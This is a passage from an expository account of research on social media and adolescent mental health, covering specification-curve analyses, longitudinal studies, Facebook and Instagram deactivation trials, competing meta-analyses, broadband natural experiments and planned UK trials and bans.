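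Orben explains in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis based on the paper, that a specification curve deals with this by running every defensible analysis instead of choosing one. Orben and Przybylski first listed the choices: how to measure wellbeing, how to measure technology use, and whether to include control variables. In the British study, teenagers answered 24 questions about their wellbeing and their parents or carers answered 25. A researcher could average any combination of the teenagers' answers or any combination of the carers', which gives (2²⁴ − 1) + (2²⁵ − 1), or about 50 million, possible measures of wellbeing. With six measures of technology use, and with or without controls, there were 603,979,752 possible analyses, of which Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004.

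Each analysis was a linear regression that produced a standardised coefficient, β, which equals the correlation when there are no control variables. The researchers then ordered the coefficients from most negative to most positive. This ordered series is the specification curve, and its median summarises the results without anyone having to choose a preferred analysis.

| Survey | Young people | Analyses | Median β | Median variance explained |
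|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | 74,814 | 372 | −.035 | 0.1% |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 268,672 | about 41,000 | −.005 | under 0.1% |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 11,872 | about 20,000 | −.032 | 0.4% |

To test whether chance could produce such medians, they removed the association from the data, drew 500 random samples from the altered data and repeated the procedure on each. No sample gave a median as large as the real one, so the tiny association between technology use and lower wellbeing was unlikely to be due to chance.

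"At most 0.4%" refers to the largest of the three medians, and some analyses found more. The median for hours of social media use in the British data was 0.9%. Other choices made the association almost disappear. Adding control variables changed the median β in the British data from −.068 to −.005. The median β was −.046 when teenagers rated their own wellbeing and about zero when their carers did. A gloomy teenager may give gloomy answers to every question, including the one about screen time, but carers may fail to notice that a child is unhappy. Twenge's choices were not the most extreme available, although about 88% of the alternatives for social media gave a weaker negative result.

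Orben and Przybylski also ran the same analyses on other variables in the surveys. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the median association with wellbeing (β) was −.049 for technology use and −.042 for eating potatoes. The association for being bullied was more than four times as large as the one for technology use. In the British study, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with wellbeing than technology use did.

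The potato comparison is a good reason not to treat a small correlation as a sign of harm, because correlations of this size turn up for things that hardly affect anyone's mood. But it does little to show that screens are harmless. In Monitoring the Future, listening to music had a negative association with wellbeing 33 times as large as that of technology, which may be because sad teenagers listen to more music rather than because music is more harmful.

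The technology figure in the comparison also covered more than social media. It averaged a question about television with one that covered game consoles, texting, YouTube and Instagram together. Retellings often left this out. The blog post *Are we underestimating digital media harm?*, for example, said the researchers had found social media to be no more linked to wellbeing than potatoes are.

### The objection about blending

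Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), and have developed their argument since. They are mainly worried about the association between social media and depression in girls, which they think is hidden when researchers average across all devices, all kinds of wellbeing and both sexes. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch call this "blending" in *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks*. Including television is the clearest example. In *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, Twenge points out that television has a weaker association with wellbeing than digital media do, and that teenagers have watched less of it since 2010, so it could not explain a rise in depression.

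Twenge, Haidt and two co-authors later ran their own specification curves on the same three surveys. After reproducing the original results, they analysed social media separately from other screens and girls separately from boys, gave each wellbeing scale equal weight, and left out control variables that social media might itself affect. For girls and social media, the median β now ranged from −.11 to −.24, or roughly 1–6% of the variance. These associations were stronger than those between girls' mental health and binge drinking or hard drug use. Twenge adds in *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small* that a Spanish team also criticised the Oxford analysis for averaging over technologies and found 1.88 times higher odds of suicidal thoughts.

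Separating girls from boys and Instagram from television is reasonable, because the claim was about girls and new media from the start. The equal weighting also makes sense, because half of the British analyses that Orben and Przybylski ran used carers' answers to a single questionnaire, and those answers showed almost no association.

The choice of control variables is harder to judge. Orben and Przybylski controlled for how close teenagers were to their parents and how they felt about school, among other things. If a girl comes to dislike school because of what her classmates post about her, her feelings about school are part of how social media harms her, and controlling for them hides some of the harm. But if she already disliked school and went online to escape it, failing to control for those feelings makes social media look worse than it is. A survey she answers on a single day can't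 show whether the dislike or the social media use came first.

Blending affects summaries of the research too. In a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), Haidt and Rausch discuss a meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, who found that social media use had a correlation of only .01 with a combined measure of wellbeing, but .13 with depression and .18 with anxiety. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reject the charge that their paper, which covered many years and countries, mixed everything together. They say they did not report their results for all years combined.

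Haidt and Rausch rely most on a study by Yvonne Kelly and colleagues (2019), which compared risks among 10,904 14-year-olds from the Millennium Cohort Study, one of the three surveys that Orben and Przybylski had used. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys spent five hours or more a day on social media. These heavy users were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than an hour. For girls, the relative risk of depression was 2.65 for heavy use, compared with 1.22 for poverty.

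In the same chapter, Haidt and Rausch take an estimate that each daily hour of use raises the odds of depression by 13% and extrapolate it to average American use, which gives a risk more than 50% higher than with little or no use. This calculation is less careful because it treats every hour as equally harmful. Twenge herself has noted that teenagers who use digital media for about an hour a day are often slightly better off than those who don't use them at all.

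### How 0.4% of variance can mean a 70% higher risk

Much of the contrast between 0.4% of the variance and a doubled risk comes from how the two figures are calculated. Suppose that, of 10,000 teenagers, 10% are heavy users and 10% are depressed, and that 16% of the heavy users are depressed, compared with 9.3% of the others.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
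| Everyone else | 840 | 8,160 | 9,000 |
| All teenagers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The relative risk is 16 divided by 9.3, or about 1.7. For two yes-or-no characteristics, the correlation is

r = (p₁ − p₀) × √[h(1 − h) / d(1 − d)],

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of depression among heavy users and everyone else, h is the share of heavy users and d is the share of depressed teenagers. Here h and d are both 10%, so the square root equals 1 and r is simply 0.16 − 0.093, or about .067. Its square is 0.0044, so heavy use explains about 0.4% of the variance in depression.

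The variance figure is so low because heavy use is a poor predictor of who is depressed. Of the 1,000 depressed teenagers, 840 are not heavy users, and most heavy users are not depressed. If heavy users had the same rate of depression as everyone else, about 93 of them would be depressed, not 160. So if heavy use caused the whole difference, ending it would prevent about 67 of the 1,000 cases. In a large country that would be many thousands of teenagers, but more than 90% of the cases would remain.

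Both descriptions can therefore be true of the same teenagers. The arithmetic resolves only part of the disagreement, because the estimates for girls are larger. Kelly's figures for girls show this if we assume, for simplicity, that 10% of girls who are not heavy users are depressed. If a quarter of girls are heavy users with 2.65 times that risk, heavy use explains about 4% of the variance, which is well above 0.4% and within the range that Twenge's team found. If the whole association were causal, the spread of heavy use to a quarter of girls would have raised the rate of depression among all girls from 10% to about 14%.

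Even that calculation could miss some of the harm. Haidt and Rausch argue that when teenagers moved their social lives online, those without accounts also lost time with their friends. A comparison of heavy and light users can't detect a change that affects both. The argument is plausible, but surveys of individual teenagers can neither confirm nor refute it.

By 2026, according to Haidt and Rausch in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, researchers widely agreed that heavy users are more likely to be depressed and anxious. They still disagreed about why. Confounding or reverse causation can produce a relative risk of 2.65, just as they can produce a correlation. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) used simulated data to show how models that ignore confounding lead to biased conclusions. Depressed teenagers do use social media differently. *Social media use in adolescents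 with and without mental health conditions* (Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,340 British 11- to 19-year-olds, using diagnoses from clinical raters. Those with a mental health condition spent more time on social media and were less happy with the number of their online friends, which is consistent with an effect in either direction.

### Following teenagers over time

Candice Odgers, an American psychologist, argued for reverse causation in a review of Haidt's book. Odgers (2024) wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". When studies found associations over time, she thought they showed that young people who already had problems used social media more, or used it differently. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* (After Babel) calls this hypothesis "reverse predictability" and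 contrasts it with Haidt's view that heavy use comes first.

Several large studies support Haidt's view that social media use comes before the decline in mental health. Among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy users of social media later had larger increases in internalising symptoms, which include anxiety, low mood and withdrawal. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study began recruiting in 2016 and enrolled 11,876 American children aged 9 and 10, according to *Probing the digital exposome*. Haidt and Rausch report that increases in these children's social media use predicted later increases in depression, while a separate analysis found that earlier internalising problems did not predict later use. These results count against reverse causation as the full explanation, but they don't exclude confounding.

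Adjusting for possible confounders can weaken the link considerably. Plackett, Sheringham and Dykxhoorn (2022), in *The longitudinal impact of social media use on adolescent mental health*, followed 3,228 young people in the UK. Before adjustment, those who spent seven or more hours a day on social media at 12 or 13 scored 3.87 points higher on a scale of difficulties two years later than those who spent none. The difference shrank after adjustment.

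*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) adjusted more thoroughly and still found an association. The Australian team used annual surveys of 1,195 children in Melbourne to compare the symptoms of teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day with those of teenagers who had used it for less than one, a year later. They adjusted for each child's earlier depression, anxiety, sleep, bullying by other children, parental support and previous social media use. The heavier users were 1.29 times as likely to have high depressive symptoms, or 6.3 more cases per 100 teenagers (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The overall result for anxiety was inconclusive.

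Their main analysis did not adjust for mental health in the same year as the social media use, because social media might already have affected it. That is a sensible reason, but the results could still partly reflect reverse causation. A girl who became depressed at 13 and started spending her evenings online would count as a heavy user that year and might well still be depressed at 14.

The largest study to separate changes within each child from differences between children found no such effect. Cheng and colleagues, at the University of Manchester and the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, used three annual surveys of 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, whose average age at the start was between 12 and 13. Girls who typically used social media more also typically had more symptoms, with a correlation of about .27, compared with .12 for boys. The team then tested whether pupils who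 used social media more than they usually did in one year had more symptoms than usual the next. The standardised effect for girls was −.006, which is practically zero, and the effect was not significant for either sex. Symptoms did not predict later social media use.

This null result is fairly precise. At the upper end of the confidence interval, three extra hours a day would raise a girl's symptoms a year later by only about 0.04 standard deviations. But within-person analyses like this one can't detect harm from use that stays equally heavy throughout the study.

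Surveys a year apart could also miss short-lived effects. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* gives the example of a teenager who compares herself unfavourably with others online all spring, unfollows some accounts and feels better by autumn. The Manchester data are consistent with such effects. In the first two years, girls who used social media more than usual also had more symptoms than usual in the same survey, but the surveys can't show whether the heavier use or the symptoms came first.

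The Manchester team tested only for effects a year later, so the Guardian's January 2026 headline that social media time "does not increase teenagers' mental health problems" was too strong. The Australian result can't settle the question either, because it compares different teenagers and relies on adjustments to account for the differences between them. The two results are compatible if heavy users have a lasting vulnerability that the Australian team did not fully measure, or if social media causes harm quickly or through years of steady use. *Massive analysis of longitudinal data* (Dolan, 2026) reports a large review that found social media use fairly consistently linked with poorer outcomes in children and teenagers. More studies of the same kind will probably make that link more certain without explaining it, which is why researchers turned to trials and natural experiments.

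### Self-reported and logged use

Almost all of these results depend on teenagers' own estimates of their use, and some of the questions were crude. One question in Monitoring the Future was how often pupils visited social networking sites, and the highest answer was "almost every day", which covers both ten minutes and six hours a day. People often overestimate their screen time, but Platformer notes that studies using logs found that teenagers often underestimate it.

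Researchers in the ABCD study compared young people's self-reported phone use with use recorded by an app. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* reports how each measure related to externalising behaviour, which includes aggression and rule-breaking. The standardised association was .07 for logged social media use and .12 for the same young people's self-reports covering the same weeks. If the self-reports contained only random errors, they should have shown the weaker association. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, young people with behaviour problems may overstate their use more than others do.

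The association was stronger when young people reported both their social media use and the outcome themselves. Scores on a questionnaire about feeling addicted to social media had an association of .15 with self-reported use over the past year but only .06 with logged use. A teenager who worries about being addicted may assume that they spend many hours on social media. At least for these outcomes, some of the link found in surveys may come from how teenagers see themselves. Logs are also limited, because they record how long an app was open but not what the user saw or did there.

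### Differences by age and between children

An average close to zero could hide harm to some children and benefit to others, perhaps depending on their age. In the Australian study, the estimated risks were highest at 12 and 13 for both sexes and then fell. For girls of that age, using social media for more than two hours rather than less than one was associated with 10.8 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100. The confidence interval was 2.7 to 18.9, so the true figure could be a quarter as large. The British study *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* linked use to lower life satisfaction at 11 to 13 in girls but at 14 and 15 in boys. The age of greatest sensitivity was therefore similar in the two studies for girls but not for boys. Cheng's team found no later effect in either sex among the Manchester pupils, who were also in this age range.

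Girls have the stronger association for some outcomes but not others. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents*, based on a British cohort, found a stronger link with depression in girls but no difference between the sexes for anxiety. In Melbourne, heavy use was linked to anxiety only in boys.

Temperament may matter as well. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground* found that, in the ABCD study, the link between social media and internalising problems varied with inhibitory control, the ability to stop oneself from acting on impulse. It found no such pattern for video games. The variation was small, and a child's self-control could influence both how much they go online and how they feel.

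Some researchers want to estimate a separate effect for each teenager. Vuorre (2025) describes this as a shift of attention away from average associations that had turned out to be negligible. But the estimates can differ even when the effects do not. If social media had exactly the same small effect on every girl, and researchers estimated it for each one from 20 days of diary entries, chance events such as an exam or a birthday would make the estimates scatter widely. Some girls would seem badly harmed, while others would seem to benefit. Researchers can show that children really differ only if the estimates vary more than chance would produce, or if the girls who seemed badly affected in one month seem so again in the next.

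## Social media: experiments and natural experiments

Most experiments on social media start with people who already use it and ask some of them, chosen at random, to stop or cut down for a few weeks. If those who stop end up happier, their recent use was probably making them less happy. If nothing changes, social media may be harmless, or a few weeks may be too short to undo the effects of years of use.

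The result also depends on what people do with the time they gain. If students replace Instagram with TikTok, the experiment tests something different than if they replace it with football.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The first large trial took place before the 2018 American midterm elections. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited adult Facebook users through advertisements that mentioned only a study of internet browsing. They asked 2,844 people how much money they would want to give up Facebook for four weeks. 58% named less than $102, and the researchers randomly selected some of this group to be offered $102 to leave. Checks of public profiles showed that more than 90% of those offered the money complied.

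Those who left gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. An index of their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, although their answers to daily text messages about how they felt showed no significant change. The effect was far smaller than the team would have estimated from correlations, the method most earlier researchers had used. The study appeared in a journal in 2020.

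That autumn two members of the team, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, helped lead a much larger trial with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. About a quarter, chosen at random, were offered $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. The others were offered $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so the trial measured the effect of five additional weeks. Meta's records show that on a typical day in those five weeks, about 90% of the comparison groups used the platform, compared with 15–20% of the people offered $150.

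Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. The Facebook effect would move an average user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. If 10% of users had a clinical problem and moods followed a bell curve, the same effect would lower that share to about 9%.

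We can learn little from the Instagram result about life without social media. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps hardly changed because they moved to TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps. People who left Facebook spent only about nine more minutes a day away from their phones.

Leaving Instagram had a larger effect among women aged 18 to 24 (0.111 standard deviations). This fits the concern about girls, but the team had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between age and sex groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook benefited people over 35 more than younger users.

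The team also used its own data to run the kinds of analysis that researchers without a trial have to rely on. Comparing different people and comparing the same people over time both gave wrong answers, sometimes in the wrong direction. This is a reason to be cautious about the teenage surveys on both sides of the dispute, including the large Manchester study that found no effect within individuals.

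Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but under the agreement the outside academics had the final say and the company could not block publication. The results came out in April 2025, four and a half years after the trial. By then, Meta had reduced political content in its feeds, and the comparison with an election season was out of date.

### Why reviews of the trials disagree

In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, who had long disputed the research on media violence, pooled 27 experiments. The average benefit of using less social media was 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and he concluded that experiments did not support the claim that social media affects mental health. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found a statistically significant benefit of 0.17 standard deviations.

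One reason for the difference is the choice of studies. Burnell's team included only randomised trials in which people cut down on or stopped using social media for a set period. After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024) points out that Ferguson also included seven studies that did not reduce use. In most of these, people looked at social media in a laboratory for 5 to 30 minutes. Such a study can show whether scrolling worsens someone's mood that afternoon, but not whether giving up an app for a month relieves depression.

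Ferguson also combined very different outcomes, such as self-esteem, loneliness and anxiety. David Stein, an independent researcher, argues in Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* that this hid effects on mental health. Reviews that look at depression separately do find slightly larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* puts the average effect at 0.28. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a June 2026 review of 35 studies, puts it at 0.22 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety.

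In the After Babel article, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch say they think the length of the trials matters most. They divided Ferguson's studies by length and found an average benefit of 0.20 in the ten that lasted at least two weeks. In the four that lasted less than a week, people who gave up social media felt worse.

Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*, objected that they had chosen these groups after seeing the data and had given small and large studies equal weight. Giving larger studies more weight, he estimated an effect of 0.18 for the longer trials, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.36. The blog After Babel then added its own weighted average of 0.16, with a narrower interval that excluded zero.

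Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed the same data without the seven studies that had not reduced use. Trials of a week or longer showed an average benefit of 0.156, and shorter ones showed an average loss of 0.175. They suggested that about three weeks might be the ideal length, but 19 studies provide limited evidence for that. Among other reviews, the June 2026 review found larger effects on depression in longer trials, whereas Burnell's team found no consistent pattern by length.

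| Evidence | People or studies | Average benefit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook trial, 2018 | 1,637 adults | 0.09 |
| Facebook trial, 2020 | 17,802 adults who completed the final survey | 0.060 |
| Instagram trial, 2020 | 13,480 adults who completed the final survey | 0.041 |
| Ferguson's review | 27 studies | 0.088, not significant |
| Burnell and colleagues' review | 32 articles, 5,544 people | 0.17 |
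| Thrul and colleagues, trials of a week or longer | Part of Ferguson's data | 0.156 |
| June 2026 review | 35 studies, 7,160 people | 0.22 for depression, 0.19 for anxiety |

The two main reviews differ less in their results than in their conclusions. When Jané reproduced Ferguson's result, the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.21, which includes the 0.17 that Burnell's team later found. Ferguson had decided in advance that an effect below 0.21 was too small to matter, and by that standard Burnell's average is too small as well. Burnell's team wrote that its results gave "only weak support" to restricting use, but Haidt and Rausch cite the same review in After Babel as evidence of "substantial declines" in symptoms. An improvement of 0.17 would lower a 10% rate of clinical problems to about 7.3%, which would matter a great deal across a country if the effect is real and lasts.

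The effect may be smaller than that. The 2020 trials, each several times larger than any earlier one, found much weaker effects than the average small trial did. Allcott and colleagues calculated a weighted average of 0.11 for seven earlier experiments. The largest effect, 0.47, came from a trial with 140 people. Selective publication may have inflated the average, as it probably did for violent games. But each large trial removed only one platform, while some of the small ones covered several, so the large trials would probably have found a smaller effect even without selective publication.

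### Expectations, withdrawal and broken limits

People who give up social media know they have done so, and most have heard that social media is bad for them, so some will report feeling better simply because they expect to. Researchers cannot use a placebo to rule this out. The 2020 trials reduced the problem by having everyone leave for at least a week, so that both groups felt they were taking part in the same kind of study. In most small trials, the comparison group kept using social media as usual.

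Results from the first few days may also mislead. Haidt and Rausch attribute the poor results of very short trials to withdrawal, like the irritability of someone who has just stopped smoking, and treat them as a sign of harm rather than of benefit. But a student who leaves a group chat may feel worse because she misses her friends. If feeling better and feeling worse both count as evidence of harm, a trial can't disprove harm. Researchers could test the withdrawal explanation by questioning the same people every few days. If it is right, people should feel worse at first and then better than they did before they stopped using social media.

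Many participants in experiments that limit social media use don't keep to the limits. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and her colleagues reported that students who limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day became less lonely. Andrea Howard's team at Carleton University in Canada tried to reproduce this result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. Across three studies, they recruited 644 iPhone users under 30 and asked some of them to use social media for no more than about half an hour a day for three weeks. Only 10% of those with a time limit kept to it for even one week. In a fourth study, with a one-hour limit and daily reminders, only two people met the target every day. Wellbeing did not differ between the groups in any of the studies.

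These results show that telling young adults to cut down is a poor treatment, but not what would have happened if they had cut down. Better compliance doesn't guarantee an effect. *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* (Collis and Eggers, 2022) tracked students' devices over much of an academic year and limited half of the students to ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Those students moved to messaging apps, spent as much time on their devices as before and had no significant change in wellbeing.

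The participants' age is the most serious limitation for a question about children. All the studies that Burnell's team reviewed involved college students or other adults, with an average age of 23. Most participants had used social media since their early teens. If using it during puberty causes the harm, these trials studied people about ten years too late to detect it.

### When one person leaves and everyone else stays

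A girl who gives up Snapchat on her own may miss the plans her classmates make there. Suppose her own use of Snapchat lowers her mood by 0.05 standard deviations, and her classmates' use lowers it by another 0.20 because they no longer come to the park. A trial that removes only her account will show a benefit of 0.05, but if the whole class left, the benefit would be 0.25. If being the only one without Snapchat also lowers her mood by 0.10, the trial will show that leaving made her worse off, even though she would be happier if everyone left.

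Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* by comparing social media to a power grid. If engineers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout, so they might conclude that demand doesn't cause blackouts. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. The substations they changed again look the same as the ones they didn't, and the engineers draw the same wrong conclusion. Randomised trials normally rely on the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, but on a social network it usually does.

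They also argue that removing a cause need not reverse its effect. Someone who has studied Spanish for years on the language app Duolingo will still speak it after a week without the app, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. Similarly, a teenager whose confidence has declined over several years may not recover it after a month without social media. A trial may also end before the benefits of stopping appear. In a two-week trial of giving up cigarettes, researchers would see smokers become irritable and gain weight, but would miss the benefits to their health.

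These are good reasons not to treat a small or null result as proof of safety, but they don't show that a larger harm exists. The effect of a whole group's use could also be smaller than the individual effect, or even beneficial, for example if shy children find friends online because everyone is there. Testing this requires data on whole groups. Bak-Coleman's team knew of no trial that had randomised people together with their friends and family.

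### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early spread was close to such a test. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then expanded from college to college, so for a time only some colleges had it. In 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin published a study that combined the dates of its arrival at colleges with surveys of students' mental health.

"Social Media and Mental Health," by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that did not have it yet. Researchers used the same method to study television's spread across American cities. Allcott and colleagues report the Facebook estimate as a decline in mental health of 0.085 standard deviations.

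The students had not volunteered to give anything up, and many of their friends got Facebook at about the same time. The estimate therefore includes some of the effects on a whole social group that individual trials miss. It is only about 40% larger than the estimate from the 2020 Facebook trial, which is little support for the idea that the effect on a connected group is many times the effect on one person. But the two studies are hard to compare, because in 2004 and 2005 Facebook had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later users, and nobody used it on a smartphone.

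The design also depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed similarly at the colleges that got it early and those that got it later. Facebook did not choose colleges at random, and it reached many selective ones early. That alone doesn't bias the result, because the method compares changes in mental health rather than levels. The result would be biased if mental health was going to worsen faster at the early colleges anyway, perhaps because competition for jobs was growing there. The students were nearly all adults, so the study doesn't show how Facebook would have affected 12-year-olds.

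The result came 18 years after Facebook opened at Harvard, when the students from the first colleges were approaching 40. Their survey answers and the dates of Facebook's arrival had existed for most of that time, much as the television records had existed before economists combined them.

### Places that got fast internet first

Other researchers compare places that got broadband early with places that got it later. Broadband made photographs and videos load quickly, which made social media more attractive.

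Haidt and Rausch reviewed studies of the spread of fast internet in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. According to their summary in After Babel, mental health worsened as fast internet spread, most of all among young people, especially young women and girls. The studies found declines in self-reported mental health, more hospital diagnoses of mental disorders and higher suicide rates. The hospital records are useful because they don't depend on teenagers' opinions of their own phone use. These studies also cover whole communities over several years, which no trial has done.

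However, broadband also brings online games, pornography, late-night streaming and new kinds of work for parents, any of which could affect a girl's mental health. To attribute the result to social media, researchers have to assume that broadband affected mental health only through social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that this assumption is hard to justify. They add that richer areas may get new infrastructure first, and that the estimates apply only to people whose behaviour changed because of the connection. Families with fast internet may also find it easier to look up symptoms and seek treatment, which would raise diagnoses without any change in illness.

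The broadband studies are therefore better evidence about the internet as a whole than about Instagram or Snapchat. Several countries show a similar pattern, which makes a local accident a less likely explanation, but in all the studies other uses of the internet could have caused the effects attributed to social media. The results also took ten to twenty years to arrive. Home broadband spread through these countries mainly in the 2000s, with fibre following later in Spain, and the European results began to appear around 2022.

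### The British government's pilot

By 2026 several governments were considering age limits like the one Australia introduced in December 2025, but there was still hardly any experimental evidence on teenagers. In March the British government announced a six-week pilot with 300 people aged 13 to 17, who would try a ban, a curfew or a one-hour daily limit, according to Coast FM's *Hundreds of teenagers to be banned from using social media* (2026).

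The pilot was shorter than planned, and its rules changed. The official report, *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* by the research company Savanta, came out on 14 July 2026. Savanta interviewed teenagers and parents in 309 households before and after a trial that ran from 2 to 31 May. One group limited each of six apps to 15 minutes a day, or up to 90 minutes in total. Another blocked the apps from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., a third removed them, and a fourth changed nothing. WhatsApp and YouTube stayed available to everyone.

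The pilot was not a randomised trial, because families chose their own group. Some also later followed the rules of a different one. Savanta warns that the pilot can't establish cause and effect. A family that volunteers to delete every app may differ in many ways from one that chooses to change nothing.

Of the 229 restricted teenagers interviewed afterwards, 136 had kept fully to the rules. Many reported sleeping better, concentrating better and spending more time with their families. The first week was often difficult, and some parents compared it to withdrawal. Haidt and Rausch would predict this pattern, but it is weak support for their view because there was no random assignment and the families had probably heard of withdrawal. Some teenagers said they felt cut off because their friends still had the apps. Savanta notes that this might be less of a problem if a restriction applied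 to everyone.

The prime minister announced a ban for under-16s on 15 June without waiting for the report, when Savanta still had about a quarter of the second interviews to do. The pilot helped show which rules families could manage. The curfew was the easiest to enforce, and teenagers broke the 15-minute limit most often. The pilot provided little evidence on whether a ban would improve teenagers' mental health.

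### The IRL Trial in Bradford

A much stronger test, the IRL ("in real life") Trial, is planned in Bradford, in the north of England. It is a joint project of Amy Orben at Cambridge and Dan Lewer of the Born in Bradford study. Orben is also one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, and the trial's design addresses part of their objection. In the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, she says that, to her team's knowledge, no high-quality study has yet removed or substantially reduced social media use among healthy under-18s and examined the results.

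About 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 are to take part in the Bradford trial. Year groups within each school will be randomly assigned to have their social media restricted or not, so classmates will have the same rules. All the pupils will install the same app, which will limit social media to an hour a day and block it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. for six weeks in the restricted year groups, and only record use in the others. According to the Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world's first major trial*, even 13-year-olds in the city use social media for about three hours a day, so the limit would be a large change if pupils kept to it.

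The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils will report on a standard questionnaire before and after the six weeks. The researchers will also measure depression, sleep, bullying and time spent with friends and family. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp are exempt because many families rely on them. Pupils may therefore move their conversations there, as the students in the trial by Collis and Eggers did.

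When a trial assigns whole year groups, each additional pupil adds less information than a separately assigned one would, because pupils in the same year share teachers, exams and quarrels. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils in a year group and ρ is the share of the variation in anxiety that lies between year groups. *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in the public trial register ISRCTN, gives a target of 4,500 pupils in 30 to 36 year groups. With 36 groups of 125 and a ρ of 0.01, the divisor is 2.24, so the trial would be about as informative as one with 2,000 separately assigned pupils. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.125 standard deviations.

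That is twice the effect of leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial. Adjusting for pupils' anxiety at the start would make the test more sensitive, but the test could still miss an effect of 0.06. A null result would be strong evidence against a large benefit from a six-week restriction, but only weak evidence against a small one. It also couldn't show what would have happened if pupils had never started using social media.

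The researchers registered the trial on 9 July 2026, before recruiting anyone. They planned to enrol pupils from 7 September 2026 to 31 March 2027 and finish the analysis by mid-summer 2027. On that schedule, the results would arrive about 20 years after most online American teenagers had begun using social networks.

The ban may leave little time for other trials like the one in Bradford. The government plans to introduce its rules for under-16s in spring 2027, after which researchers will find it hard to recruit a comparison group of 13-year-olds who are free to use social media. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that also funds the Bradford trial, is paying £9.3 million for ten studies of the ban. EconoTimes' *Wellcome Funds 10 Projects to Assess UK Social Media Limits for Children* (2026) reports that the studies will involve more than 300,000 young people and compare their mental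 health before and after the rules begin.

A before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of everything else that changed in 2027. Researchers can do better by comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, who can keep their accounts, much as Wang compared Chinese students just below and just above the age limit for online games. But the ban may affect 16-year-olds too, because many have younger friends who will have lost their accounts.

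## How social media harm came to be accepted

Governments, courts and scientific bodies took positions on social media before anyone had run a good trial on teenagers. They often disagreed, partly because they were answering different questions.

### Two American reviews in 2023

In May 2023 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, issued an advisory called *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*. It described benefits as well as risks, and relied partly on the study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15. In that study, those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of poor mental health. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises his office's conclusion as being that there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether social media was safe enough for children.

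In December a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published a review of much the same research. The committee concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. It accepted that some teenagers come to harm online and asked for design standards and better access to company data.

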